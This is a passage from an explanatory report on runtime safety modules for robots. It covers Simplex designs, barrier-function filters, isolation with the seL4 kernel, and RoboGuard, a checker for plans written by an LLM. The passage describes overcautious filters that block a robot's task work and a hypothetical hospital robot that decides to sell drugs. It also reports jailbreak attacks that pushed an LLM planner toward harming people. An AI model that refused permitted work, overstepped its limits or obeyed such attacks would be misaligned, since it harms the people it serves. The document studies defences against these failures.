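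The backup can be far less capable than the core. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex, since the backup only has to maintain or recover safety. A backup that just brakes is enough for many robots.

### When the robot has to brake

Suppose a robot approaches a person who is standing still. It moves at up to 1 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², and must stay at least 0.5 metres away. The module checks the distance every 0.1 seconds. It has to start braking while there is still room for three things:

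- the minimum gap, 0.5 m
- the distance the robot covers before the next check, 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 m
- the braking distance, 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 m

The total is 0.85 metres, so the backup controller takes over as soon as a reading is 0.85 metres or less. If a reading is just above 0.85, the core keeps control for one more cycle. The next reading is just above 0.75, and the robot stops just outside the 0.5-metre limit.

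An engineer who forgot the 0.1 metres the robot travels in one cycle would set the threshold at 0.75 metres. After a reading of 0.76, the robot would continue to 0.66 before braking and stop 0.41 metres from the person. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) measured the effect of this mistake on a simulated car. A module that ignored the time between decisions kept the car safe in 5 to 11 of 100 runs, depending on the length of the cycle. Allowing for one cycle raised this to between 67 and 89.

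The module also has to run on time. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) tested a command filter on a real humanoid with a planned control cycle of 20 milliseconds. Calculating the safe command took about half a millisecond on average, but the whole control loop overran its cycle 417 times in one set-up and 44 times in the other. The braking rule should therefore use the longest cycle that can occur, not the planned one.

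The rule uses the robot's top speed, so it holds whatever the core commands. But if an update raised the top speed to 1.5 m/s, the threshold would have to be about 1.21 metres. With the old threshold, the robot could stop only 14 centimetres from the person. Engineers therefore have to check that a new core can't drive the robot faster than the top speed used in the proof.

### Black-Box Simplex

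Proving that a backup controller is safe is fairly easy for a robot that can brake to a halt. It is much harder for a group of aircraft flying towards the same point. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this proof with a check of each plan at run time. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery.) Each cycle has five steps:

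1. The core proposes a command.
2. The backup controller plans a sequence of commands that begins with the core's command and is meant to end in a safe state.
3. A decision module simulates the sequence. It accepts the sequence only if the robot would stay safe throughout, and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever. Mehmood and colleagues call such a sequence permanently safe.
4. If the decision module accepts the sequence, it stores it in place of the old one. If it rejects the sequence or runs out of time, it keeps the old one.
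5. The robot carries out the first command in the stored sequence. The module then removes that command, unless it is the only one left.

Suppose the robot from the braking example is 0.9 metres from the person and moving at 1 m/s. The new plan is to continue for one cycle and then brake, which would leave it at 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.25 = 0.55 metres. The module accepts this plan, and the robot moves to 0.8 metres. A second such plan would end at 0.45 metres, so the module rejects it. The robot instead follows the rest of the stored plan, which is to brake, and stops at 0.55 metres.

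The safety proof depends on the stored sequence always being permanently safe from the robot's current state. This is true at the start if, for example, the robot is at rest and the sequence keeps it there. After the robot carries out one command, the rest of the sequence is still permanently safe, and the module only replaces a sequence with another that has passed the check. The condition therefore holds at every step, even if the core and the backup controller both produce nonsense. Engineers still have to verify the decision module and show that its simulation covers what the robot might do.

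This proof would also hold for a decision module that rejected every new plan, but the robot would never leave its starting point. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which they call transparency. The core keeps control at every step if three conditions hold: a permanently safe sequence exists after each of its commands, the backup controller always finds a suitable sequence, and the decision module accepts every permanently safe sequence. A real backup controller probably won't always find a suitable sequence, so the robot may sometimes reject a harmless command.

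Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two sets of simulations. In one, 12 robots started around a circle and had to reach the opposite side. The decision module rejected the proposed plan 10 times, but all the robots still reached their targets. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724, above the minimum allowed distance of 1.7.

The other simulations used models of F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The backup controller used neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft.

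| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the original system | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the original system was safe but sent them on much larger detours than necessary. The additional check in Black-Box Simplex made the system less cautious here, so the aircraft stayed closer to their intended paths.

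These results depend on fast simulation. The team's laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the system made a decision every two seconds. Between decisions, the laptop could simulate 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, but only about 7 seconds each for 15. A real system of that size would probably need more computing power. If a check finished late, the aircraft would follow the stored plan, so a slow computer would make the system more cautious but not unsafe.

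### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces an unsafe command with one from the backup controller. A command filter instead searches for the safe command closest to the one the core requested. Many filters do this with a control barrier function, *h*(*x*), which measures the robot's remaining safety margin in state *x*. The function is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge.

The filter lets the margin shrink, but only slowly when little of it is left. When the margin reaches zero, it may not shrink at all. In symbols, a command *u* must satisfy

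*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*))

where *ḣ* is the rate at which the margin changes under that command. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and increases with it. Engineers often just multiply the margin by a constant, which they also call α. If several commands satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one with the smallest difference from the core's request.

For the robot approaching a person, the margin is *h* = *d* − 0.5, where *d* is the distance in metres. If the robot approaches at speed *v*, the margin changes at a rate of −*v*, so the condition becomes

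*v* ≤ α(*d* − 0.5)

If α is 1 per second and the distance is 0.9 metres, the speed limit is 0.4 m/s. The filter then reduces a request of 1.0 m/s from the core to 0.4 m/s, but passes a request of 0.3 m/s unchanged.

If the core keeps commanding full speed, the margin shrinks from 0.4 metres to about 0.15 after one second and 0.05 after two. The robot approaches the limit without crossing it.

α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α = 1, it starts to slow the robot 1.5 metres from the person, compared with 0.85 metres for the switching rule, but the robot never has to brake harder than 1 m/s². With α = 5, it allows full speed until 0.7 metres. The robot needs 0.25 metres to stop, so it would end up 0.45 metres from the person. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a vehicle avoiding obstacles. Raising α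 from 5 to 10 halved the vehicle's smallest margin, though none of the 12 runs became unsafe.

Engineers therefore have to prove that, in every safe state, the robot can physically carry out at least one command that satisfies the condition. This property is the filter's version of availability. They can make the proof easier by subtracting the braking distance from the margin, so a fast robot has a smaller margin than a slow one.

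If the person walks towards the robot at 0.6 m/s, the limit at 0.9 metres becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 m/s. The robot has to back away at 0.2 m/s, so the proof also depends on free space behind the robot.

Hobbs and colleagues compared Simplex with barrier-function filters in a simulation of the car and the wall, with ten decisions per second. Simplex switched abruptly between full acceleration and full braking, which can wear out motors and make passengers uncomfortable. The filters slowed the car more gradually but were slightly more cautious. However, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) lists rapid switching as a drawback of safety filters, so smoothness probably depends on the design.

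### Comparison with an ethical planner

None of these designs requires the core to propose a safe alternative. They differ mainly in where that alternative comes from and how much engineers have to verify:

| Design | What the core must provide | What engineers must verify | Where the safe alternative comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A command | The backup controller and the switching logic | The backup controller |
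| Black-Box Simplex | A command | The decision module, its model of the robot and the first stored sequence | The last sequence that passed the check |
| Command filter | A command | The barrier condition, the filter, and that the robot can always satisfy the condition | The closest command that satisfies the condition |
| Ethical layer with a planner | Tasks that serve its goal | The decision rules, the simulation, the planner and the rule that starts it | The Planner Module |

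To fully guarantee protection, engineers would need to verify everything listed in the table. In the 2019 ethical layer, they had formally verified only the decision rules.

### The cost of over-caution

The main criticism of these modules is that they can keep a robot safe by stopping it from doing its job. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, measured how large this cost can be. They compared a filter that only avoids failures with one that also keeps the robot able to reach its goal and stay there safely. Each filter ran 1,000 times on each of two simulated tasks, a race between small cars and a four-legged robot jumping a 25-centimetre gap:

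| | Filter that only avoids failures | Filter that also protects the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Races without a collision | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Successful overtakes per race | 1.00 | 9.63 |
| Jumps without a safety failure | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Successful jumps | 0.7% | 86.9% |

The filter that only avoided failures was almost useless for jumping, and its conservatism did not make the robot safer. In the races, it left the car stuck behind a slower opponent.

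This happens because an ordinary filter has no information about the task. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that a filter acts only on the current state and relies on the main controller to make progress. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most run-time checks focus on immediate safety, such as avoiding collisions, and not on whether the vehicle can still complete its mission.

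A robot can also get stuck permanently. Suppose a person stands exactly between the robot and its destination, and the core keeps requesting a straight path. The filter reduces the speed almost to zero but never adds a sideways movement, because that would be further from the core's request. The robot stays there until the person moves or the core plans another route. Control theorists call these resting points undesired equilibria, and *When are safety filters safe* (2025) cites two earlier papers about them.

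The filter that Oh and colleagues recommend avoids much of this drawback, but it makes the module less independent. Designers have to define the goal and train the filter for it, so a robot with a new task may need a new filter. The formal guarantee also depends on exact calculations, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that it does not automatically extend to the neural networks that approximate them.

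Other modules have reduced task performance much less. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports that a filter around a neural-network policy cut collisions from 66% to 27% of runs, with no significant change in task success. On the humanoid, the filter changed 8% of the eligible commands in one set-up and 27% in the other. These percentages don't show how much work the robot lost, because a small correction counts the same as a full stop.

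Developers should therefore report success separately from safety. *CSymPlan* (2026), which describes a controller for robot arms, counts safe stops and completed tasks separately, and also reports their sum as a "safe-resolution rate". A robot that never moved would score 100% on that measure, so it is informative only alongside the success rate.

Engineers can reduce over-caution by proving that the backup works from more states, which lets the core stay in control in more of them. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) combined advance and run-time calculations, and more than doubled the region in which the backup could provably balance an inverted pendulum. Jäger and colleagues use several backup controllers and work out at run time which can recover from the current state.

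Another option is to help the core avoid triggering the backup. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller sends the core limited information to reduce unnecessary takeovers. But the core must be able to use this information, so this option gives up some of the benefit of leaving the core unchanged.

An overcautious module can also make people less safe if it leads them to switch it off. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, rolls it level and pulls up. In May 2016, it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot expected pilots to turn the system off after a single false activation. Its developers therefore ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" in their requirements. They set the timing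 through tests with pilots, and considered an automatic recovery justified only if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

### Why stopping is easier to guarantee than a rescue

Whether a robot can stop depends mostly on the robot itself. In the braking example, the engineer needs the robot's top speed, braking rate and cycle time, and can measure all three in advance. A rescue also depends on where the person is going, how fast they are walking and whether they will stop when the robot blocks their path.

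A robot that has stopped can also usually stay stopped, so a simulation that ends with the robot safely at rest covers everything it will do afterwards. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but Hobbs and colleagues note that it can circle in a safe area. After a rescue, the person may walk around the robot and head for the hole again, so the module has to keep predicting what they will do.

The biggest difference between stopping and rescuing someone is whether the module can keep the action available. It can keep the robot able to stop by rejecting any command that would remove that ability, but doing the same for a rescue would be very restrictive. Suppose a person is 2.8 metres from a hole and could start walking towards it at 1.4 m/s. They would reach it in two seconds, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s can travel only 2 metres. To guarantee a rescue, the module would have to keep the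 robot within 2 metres of a suitable blocking position whenever the person was that close to the hole. If the fridge were 5 metres from that position, the robot could not fetch the beer, even if the person never moved.

A designer could accept this restriction for a robot whose main job is to guard the hole. For a household robot, it is more realistic to guarantee that it can always stop and to have it attempt rescues when it can.

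A robot could have both kinds of module, with an ethical layer choosing its tasks and a command filter checking its movements. But the two modules can work against each other. In the NAO trials, the "human" walked at 0.02 m/s and stopped when the ethical robot was within 0.5 metres. With the filter from the earlier example, a robot standing in the way would have to start backing away when the "human" was 0.52 metres away. The "human" would never come within 0.5 metres, so they would keep walking towards the danger as the robot retreated in front of them.

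Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to handle such conflicts in aircraft. A single integrated module can account for all the limits together and may find a better action, but it costs more to develop. Separate modules are easier to verify individually, but another component then has to prioritize the limits when the aircraft can't respect them all. For the robot in the person's path, that component would have to let the ethical layer override the 0.5-metre limit during a rescue, and engineers would have to verify that it did so at no other time.

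## Sensors, predictions and isolation on which the proof depends

A safety module with its own code, rules and planner can still rely on the rest of the robot. It needs forecasts of what the robot will do, sensor readings and a computer to run on. If it shares any of these with the core controller, a fault in the shared part can make the module fail even if the engineers' proofs about it are correct.

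### The module's model of the core controller

The ethical layer built by Bremner and colleagues uses a model of the core controller to predict the result of a task. Vanderelst and Winfield say this model should be "sufficiently accurate", and that how accurate depends on the application. The model could represent the robot as a point moving in a straight line, or it could be a detailed physics simulation.

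A new core that takes wider detours can make these forecasts wrong even though the choice property still holds. Suppose a person will reach a blocking position in 3.2 seconds, and the robot is 2.5 metres from it. The model assumes that the robot drives straight there at 1 m/s, so it predicts that the robot will arrive in 2.5 seconds. A new core keeps further from furniture, so the route is 3.5 metres long. The module correctly follows its forecast and chooses the blocking position, but the robot arrives 0.3 seconds late.

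Engineers could avoid this by running the core's own code inside the simulation. The forecasts would change with every update to the core and include its mistakes. But the module would contain a large unverified program, and nobody could test it without the core. A bug that crashed the core could also crash the simulation, leaving the robot without a working safety module when the core failed.

A simpler option, and probably the better one for most robots, is to replace the exact prediction with a limit. Suppose engineers sent the new core on 1,000 trips and none took more than 1.5 times as long as a straight line would. The module would then multiply every straight-line time by 1.5. In the example, it would predict that the robot would arrive after 3.75 seconds, reject the position and consider one further along the person's path. It would sometimes reject a rescue that would have worked,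 and a limit based on trials could still be wrong. But the module would need no information about how the core plans its routes, and engineers could repeat the trips after each update.

Some newer designs predict something other than movement. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* describes a governor that estimates the risk in the intention behind a command and leaves physical hazards to conventional safety controllers. A change in how the core moves the arm may therefore affect this governor less, but the governor depends on a learned estimate of risk and on another controller to detect physical hazards.

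### When both parts use the same sensors

In the 2019 trials, the same cameras supplied the positions that the robot used for steering and for the ethical layer's simulation. This is convenient in a laboratory, but one wrong position can cause errors in both.

Suppose the household robot also has one set of cameras. A person is 4.2 metres from the centre of the hole, which is 0.6 metres wide, and is walking straight towards it at 1.4 m/s. Someone has knocked a camera, so the tracking software places the person 1 metre to the left of where they really are. The robot has the hole in the right place because it uses a stored map. No other fault is needed for the rescue to fail:

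1. The tracking software sends the wrong position to the core controller and the safety module.
2. The module's simulation extends the person's path and predicts that they will pass 0.7 metres from the edge of the hole.
3. It rates the person as safe whether the robot goes to the fridge or waits, so the planner never starts.
4. The module compares the two tasks correctly and lets the robot go to the fridge.
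5. About three seconds after the first reading, the person falls into the hole.

The core can't detect the mistake because it steers by the same position. A wider safety margin might not help either. With the 1.5-metre threshold from the NAO trials, the module would start its planner, but the planner would place its blocking points on the predicted path, 1 metre to the left of the real one. A person who stops only when the robot is within half a metre would walk past it.

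A common mode failure is an event that makes supposedly independent parts fail together. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) collects examples from aviation and spaceflight. The Ariane 5 rocket had two navigation units with identical software. A numeric overflow shut down the backup and then the main unit, and the rocket was lost. In 2020, all three primary flight control computers on an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet from the end of the runway. No other problem of this type had been reported in more than 8.7 million flight cycles with that software.

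A core controller and a safety module are different programs, so the same bug is less likely to affect both. But different programs can still share mistakes. Ashmore and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 students each wrote a program for the same requirements. The programs shared more faults than one would expect if the faults were independent. Writing several versions also doesn't protect against a wrong requirement, such as a map that leaves out the hole.

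A second sensor of a different kind, such as a laser scanner on the robot, would help with the knocked camera. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any hour. If the failures were independent, both sensors would fail together about once every million hours. But if 5% of each sensor's failures came from a cause that disabled both, such as a fault in a shared power supply, they would fail together about once every 20,000 hours. Engineers therefore gain more from removing shared causes of failure than from making either sensor slightly more reliable.

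The module also needs a rule for when two sensors report different positions for the same person. It could simulate the person at both positions and act on the more dangerous result. In the example, the scanner's reading would start the planner, which would propose blocking points on both paths. However, a faulty scanner could then make the robot step in front of people who were in no danger.

### Monitoring assumptions while the robot runs

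Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind their three-task proof may be wrong. One response is for the robot to check them as it works. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) do this with a formal description of the robot's surroundings. Before the robot runs, the description determines which inputs the model checker tries. While it runs, a monitor compares real events with the same description. If the two don't match, Ferrando and colleagues point out, engineers can no longer guarantee that the system behaves well.

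Using one description for both the proof's assumptions and the monitor's rules prevents the monitor from approving a situation that the proof doesn't cover. Engineers could easily introduce this error if they wrote the two separately.

The description is a "trace expression", which defines the sequences of events that the engineers expect. For example, it could state that the robot receives a new position for the person after every decision. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018) uses trace expressions instead of the more common temporal logic because they can express more, including some patterns that require counting, such as a series of requests followed by exactly the same number of replies. The worked examples archived by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) are two cruise-control programs, with descriptions of the environments they run in.

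*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) calculates an assumption for a system that uses a neural network, so engineers don't have to think of every assumption themselves. The method takes a safety property and a model of the rest of the system, and finds the sequences of network outputs that could lead to a violation. Removing those sequences leaves the weakest assumption, the one that rules out no more than it has to. A monitor can then check the network's outputs against it. This avoids analysing the network, but the result still depends on the model of the rest of the system.

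Detecting a violation is only useful if the robot can respond to it. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* suggests that the system should then reason about whether it is still safe, which leaves the response to the designer. For the household robot, different assumptions call for different responses:

| Assumption | How the robot could check it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| One task beats all the others | See whether the module has selected a task | Use a fixed order to break the tie |
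| The module decides at least once a second | Use a watchdog timer, which raises an alarm if the module does not signal in time | Stop the robot |
| The robot moves as fast as its model predicts | Compare predicted and actual positions | Use a lower speed in the simulation |
| The person's position is accurate | Compare two different sensors | Act on the more dangerous position |

Stopping is often the easiest response, but it protects the person only if the robot is already in their path. The response also should not rely on the assumption that has just failed. For example, a robot that has lost track of a person can't safely plan a route around them.

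A monitor can also detect a problem too late. If it takes one second to detect that the robot is moving too slowly, a person walking at 1.4 m/s has already covered 1.4 metres. If the monitor gets its data from the knocked camera, it will detect no fault, because a person walking past a hole is consistent with the assumptions.

### Shared memory, processor time and motors

Robots often run many programs on one computer, but a proof about the module assumes that only the module changes its own data. Without memory protection, a bug in the core could overwrite the danger threshold, changing it from 1.5 metres to 0.15, and the module would then apply its rules correctly but with the wrong threshold.

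The core can also take processor time that the module needs. If the core's image processing occupied the processor for four seconds, a person walking at 1.4 m/s would cover 5.6 metres before the module's next decision.

The proof also requires that the core have no route to the motors that bypasses the module. If the two programs exchange tasks through shared memory, the core may have a less obvious route. After the module approves "wait", the core could replace it with "go to the fridge" before the action layer reads it.

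Testing the module alone would reveal none of these faults. Engineers can prevent many of them by running the programs on separate computers, as in the nuclear shutdown systems. If the programs have to share a computer, the operating system's kernel has to keep them apart by controlling their access to memory and the processor and their communication with each other.

### The seL4 kernel and the HACMS vehicles

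seL4 is a small kernel with about 10,000 lines of code in the programming language C. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a proof that this code behaves only in ways that its formal specification predicts. Two further results concern isolation:

- **Integrity:** whatever a program does, it can't change data that the access policy doesn't allow it to change.
- **Authority confinement:** a program can never gain more access than the policy gives it.

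On the household robot, the policy could let the core send messages to the safety module and let only the module send commands to the motors. A faulty core could then send nonsense to the module, but it could not change the module's threshold, replace a task the module had approved, or gain access to the motors later.

Researchers used seL4 in this way in the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In one of its vehicles, a small quadcopter, the designers put the camera software and the wireless link in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine could reach the flight computer only through a component that checked whether commands came from the ground station. That component was placed like a safety module between the core and the motors.

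Another vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size autonomous helicopter. In 2013, professional testers broke into its original software and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers then moved all of its mission computer's software into one virtual machine on the seL4 kernel, later divided it among several virtual machines, and finally rewrote the most important parts to run directly on the kernel.

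In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while the testers attacked it. They had all the code and documentation, and the developers had given them full control of the camera's virtual machine. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation. This is strong evidence that isolation can work on a real vehicle, although one flight can't rule out every kind of attack.

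Isolation does not make the data correct. Attackers who controlled the helicopter's camera software could still send false data to the component that managed the mission, so that component had to check what it received. Similarly, a faulty camera program could report the person in the wrong place even if seL4 prevented it from changing the household robot's module.

The integrity result is also limited to data, so it doesn't show that the module runs often enough. Researchers have separately calculated the longest time seL4's own operations can take, but engineers still have to schedule the module so that it makes each decision in time, and check that the core can't delay it.

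The policy must also be correct. A system like the helicopter's has tens of thousands of kernel objects and access rights, too many to set up reliably by hand. The HACMS developers therefore used a tool that generates the settings from a diagram of the components and proves that the settings match the diagram. They still relied on an informal argument to connect these proofs to the safety of the whole vehicle. The approach works best when the components stay the same while the system runs, and when safety depends on only a few small trusted ones. A safety module with simple rules meets the second condition more easily than one with a large simulator and a planner.

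### Independence in safety standards

Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, if software for safety functions shares a system with other software, all of it must meet the requirements for the most critical function unless the designers can show that the parts are sufficiently independent. They must either achieve independence in both memory and timing or show that they can control any violation of it.

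Suppose a robot has a safety module of 10,000 lines and a core controller of 500,000. Without evidence that the module is independent of the controller, the manufacturer would have to develop all 510,000 lines to the module's standard, rather than just 10,000. A separate module therefore reduces this work only if the manufacturer can show that it is independent.

Ashmore and colleagues report that IEC 61508 also requires an analysis of common causes of failure and effective defences against any credible ones. But it gives no formula for combining defences, and Ashmore and colleagues find no standard way to measure how much protection a combination provides.

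ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, uses the term "freedom from interference" to mean that a failure in one part can't spread to another and cause it to violate a safety requirement. If designers can't show this for ordinary software that shares a system with safety software, they must develop the ordinary software to the safety software's level. The standard's guidance covers interference through memory, timing and the exchange of information.

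ISO 26262 defines independence more strictly than freedom from interference, because independent parts must also not fail from a common cause. In the household robot, running the core and the module in separate seL4 partitions could provide much of the evidence for freedom from interference, but the two would still not be independent if they shared a camera.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It sets requirements for safety functions, such as emergency stops and speed limits, and for how reliably the control system must perform them. It relies mainly on general machinery standards, including ISO 13849-1, for the design of that control system. A manufacturer must therefore show that each safety function is still reliable enough when it shares a controller with ordinary software. The standard does not cover household robots, and its safety functions are much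 simpler than an ethical layer that ranks tasks.

According to Ashmore and colleagues, the aviation software standard DO-178C similarly allows several components to run on the same hardware if partitioning keeps them from affecting each other's code, inputs, outputs or stored data. An ethical layer has to receive the core's proposals, so its designers have to permit that exchange and rule out any other.

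### Ethical control in the operating system

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, argue that adding a safety module on top of a robot's ordinary software doesn't go far enough, because someone can remove the module or install other software that bypasses it. They compare such a module to a car's speed limiter, which owners can often disable while the car still drives normally.

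They illustrate the danger with a story about a hospital robot in 2084. The hospital company installs a "deep empathy" module from another manufacturer. While caring for a dying man whose young daughter will be left without support, the robot comes across a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells illegal drugs to provide for his family. The new module decides that the robot should do the same.

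A simplified version shows why checking each module separately might not prevent this. The empathy module gives the robot a duty to take care of the patient's needs. An information module reports that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn it. The robot's general knowledge includes the facts that the only remaining way to get money is to sell drugs and that selling drugs is illegal. Each module passes its own check because neither contains both the duty and the facts about money. But when Govindarajulu and Bringsjord combined the modules, the general knowledge and the robot's rule against illegal acts, an automated theorem prover found the contradiction.

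One proposal is to place an "ethical substrate" between the robot's high-level software and its sensors and motors. The substrate would have to approve every planned action, including those from modules installed later. Ideally, it would also check every change to the software. If a new module caused a contradiction, the substrate could reject it or look for the smallest change that would remove the contradiction.

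This proposal is mostly an argument for a stronger form of separation. The substrate checks what the rest of the software proposes and is placed where nothing can bypass it. The objection is to modules that are easy to remove, and easy removal is also a problem for anyone who relies on a proof about the module.

Putting all the ethical reasoning into the operating system would make verification harder, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge. Their approach uses very expressive logics, and they note that few people have the training to verify software formally. It would probably be better to keep the kernel small and run the ethical rules in their own protected partition, with sole access to the motors. Installed modules could not bypass the rules, and engineers could verify the kernel and the rules separately.

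The combined check also creates a new dependence on the core, because it uses each module's declaration of its knowledge and duties. If the empathy module's declaration left out its duty to the patient, the check at installation would find no contradiction. The substrate could still block the sale of drugs later, but only if it detected what the robot was about to do.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also want to stop thieves from removing a robot's ethical controls. Placing the controls in the operating system would make this harder, but someone with the robot and enough time may be able to replace the operating system too. Their own robot did not yet meet the requirement, partly because they had no access to the operating systems of medical or military robots. It ran its ethical reasoning only when it classified a situation as ethically charged.

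### Turning an ethical robot against people

Vanderelst and Winfield raise a different objection in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. A robot that protects people has to predict what they will do, and may need to represent what they want. Someone who changes the robot's ranking can use the same predictions to exploit or harm those people, and the change can be very small, as in the button game. A proof about the original ranking gives no protection after such a change.

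In the version published in 2018, Vanderelst and Winfield consider who might make such a change. A dishonest manufacturer could build in subtle behaviour that exploits its customers. A user or support engineer could choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. Vanderelst and Winfield consider attackers the most serious risk, because an ethical robot concentrates control over its behaviour in a few rules. They accept that attackers can also take over robots without explicit ethics, but think turning those into weapons is much harder.

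Integrity protection helps ensure that the safety module runs the rules the manufacturer approved. The robot can check the rules' digital signature before it starts, and an isolating kernel can then keep a compromised core from changing them. A separate module makes both easier, because its rules are short and should change much less often than the core. The manufacturer can therefore guard the key that signs the rules more closely than the one it uses for everyday updates.

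A determined attacker might still steal the key, which is one reason Vanderelst and Winfield consider encryption and authentication insufficient. A signature also doesn't protect against a manufacturer that approves harmful rules. An outside body could run the model checker on the rules the manufacturer ships, and a reversed priority would immediately fail the check. A subtler change might pass if it violated none of the properties the body had thought to check. Correct rules can still lead to harm if an attacker feeds them false sensor data.

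Designers also have to decide what happens when the check fails. In the 2016 version, Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that the robot stop working if it can't authenticate its rules with a secure server. In the 2018 version, they suggest that it continue without its ethical rules. The later suggestion keeps the robot useful, but an attacker could remove those rules just by blocking the connection. The earlier one avoids this, but a network fault could immobilise the robot when someone needed its help.

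A compromise is to switch off only the abilities that need the missing rules. *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* proposes this for robots with several ethics modules, so that a robot without valid traffic rules could not drive. A household robot could keep a simple, separately protected stopping function and switch off any task that requires approaching people.

In the 2016 version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield called ethical robots a pragmatic solution that needed laws and governance to prevent misuse. In the 2018 version, they had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all, even with strong governance. Those doubts seem most justified for modules that predict how people will respond to the robot, because an attacker could use the predictions to deceive them. An attacker who disabled a braking module could cause a collision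 but couldn't use the module to deceive anyone.

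## Learned controllers and external safety checks

Many newer robots use a large neural network as their core controller. In some, a large language model (LLM) writes a plan, such as "go to the kitchen, then inspect the table", and ordinary software carries out each step. Others use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements.

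Engineers can't model-check a controller built around a vision-language-action (VLA) model the way Bremner and colleagues checked their decision module. Even that check took about three days per property with only three tasks. A VLA can have billions of parameters, and a small colour image of 224 × 224 pixels gives it 150,528 numbers as input. A VLA also has no separate section of code for its safety rules that engineers could check on its own.

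Developers also change these networks often. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes training in stages, first on images and text, then on recorded demonstrations of robot tasks, and sometimes on feedback about which behaviour people prefer. Repeating any stage changes the core controller, even if the program around the network stays the same. A proof that holds for every core controller is therefore more useful for these networks than for a hand-written controller that rarely changes.

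Some developers add an external check and leave the network alone. Others train the network itself to behave safely.

### A logic checker for a language model's plans

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard, an external check for robots that get their plans from an LLM. It works in two steps:

1. A second LLM receives a map of the robot's surroundings and a few general safety rules. It turns them into constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time.
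2. A logic checker compares the plan with the constraints. It passes a plan that satisfies them and replaces one that doesn't.

The second LLM never receives the user's instructions, so a user's prompt can't make it drop a constraint. In one trial, the planner was instructed to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot had found someone and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that stopped the robot from driving into them.

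The tests used a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, with GPT-4o as the planner. Ravichandran and colleagues tried to make the robot behave in seven harmful ways, such as blocking an emergency exit. The planner refused nearly all direct requests, but in simulation the most effective attack on its safeguards succeeded in 92.3% of attempts. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, and the robot still completed every safe task. Attackers with access to RoboGuard's internal state succeeded in 5.2% of attempts. On the physical robot, the most effective attack succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it.

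Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the checker's output satisfies the constraints whatever plan it receives. Like the choice property, this result holds for any planner, including one retrained every week. Engineers can verify the checker on its own because it needs only the plan, the constraints and a list of the actions possible in each place.

However, the result doesn't show that the constraints are right. The remaining failures came from the LLM that writes them, which sometimes had to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped the LLM from reasoning step by step before writing the constraints, the success rate of attacks rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, even though the checker and its proof hadn't changed.

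The planner and the second LLM also both used GPT-4o, so they could make the same mistakes. If GPT-4o did not recognise a cleaning product as poisonous, the planner could put the bottle next to a child and the second LLM could fail to write a constraint against it. Using a different model for the constraints would reduce this risk. Engineers could also keep that model fixed when they update the planner, so their earlier tests of the constraints would still apply.

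In these tests, RoboGuard's rules required the robot to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone and stay out of hazardous areas. None of them required it to help anyone. In the fridge example, RoboGuard would probably accept a plan to fetch the beer while the person walks towards the hole, because the robot itself would not be harming them.
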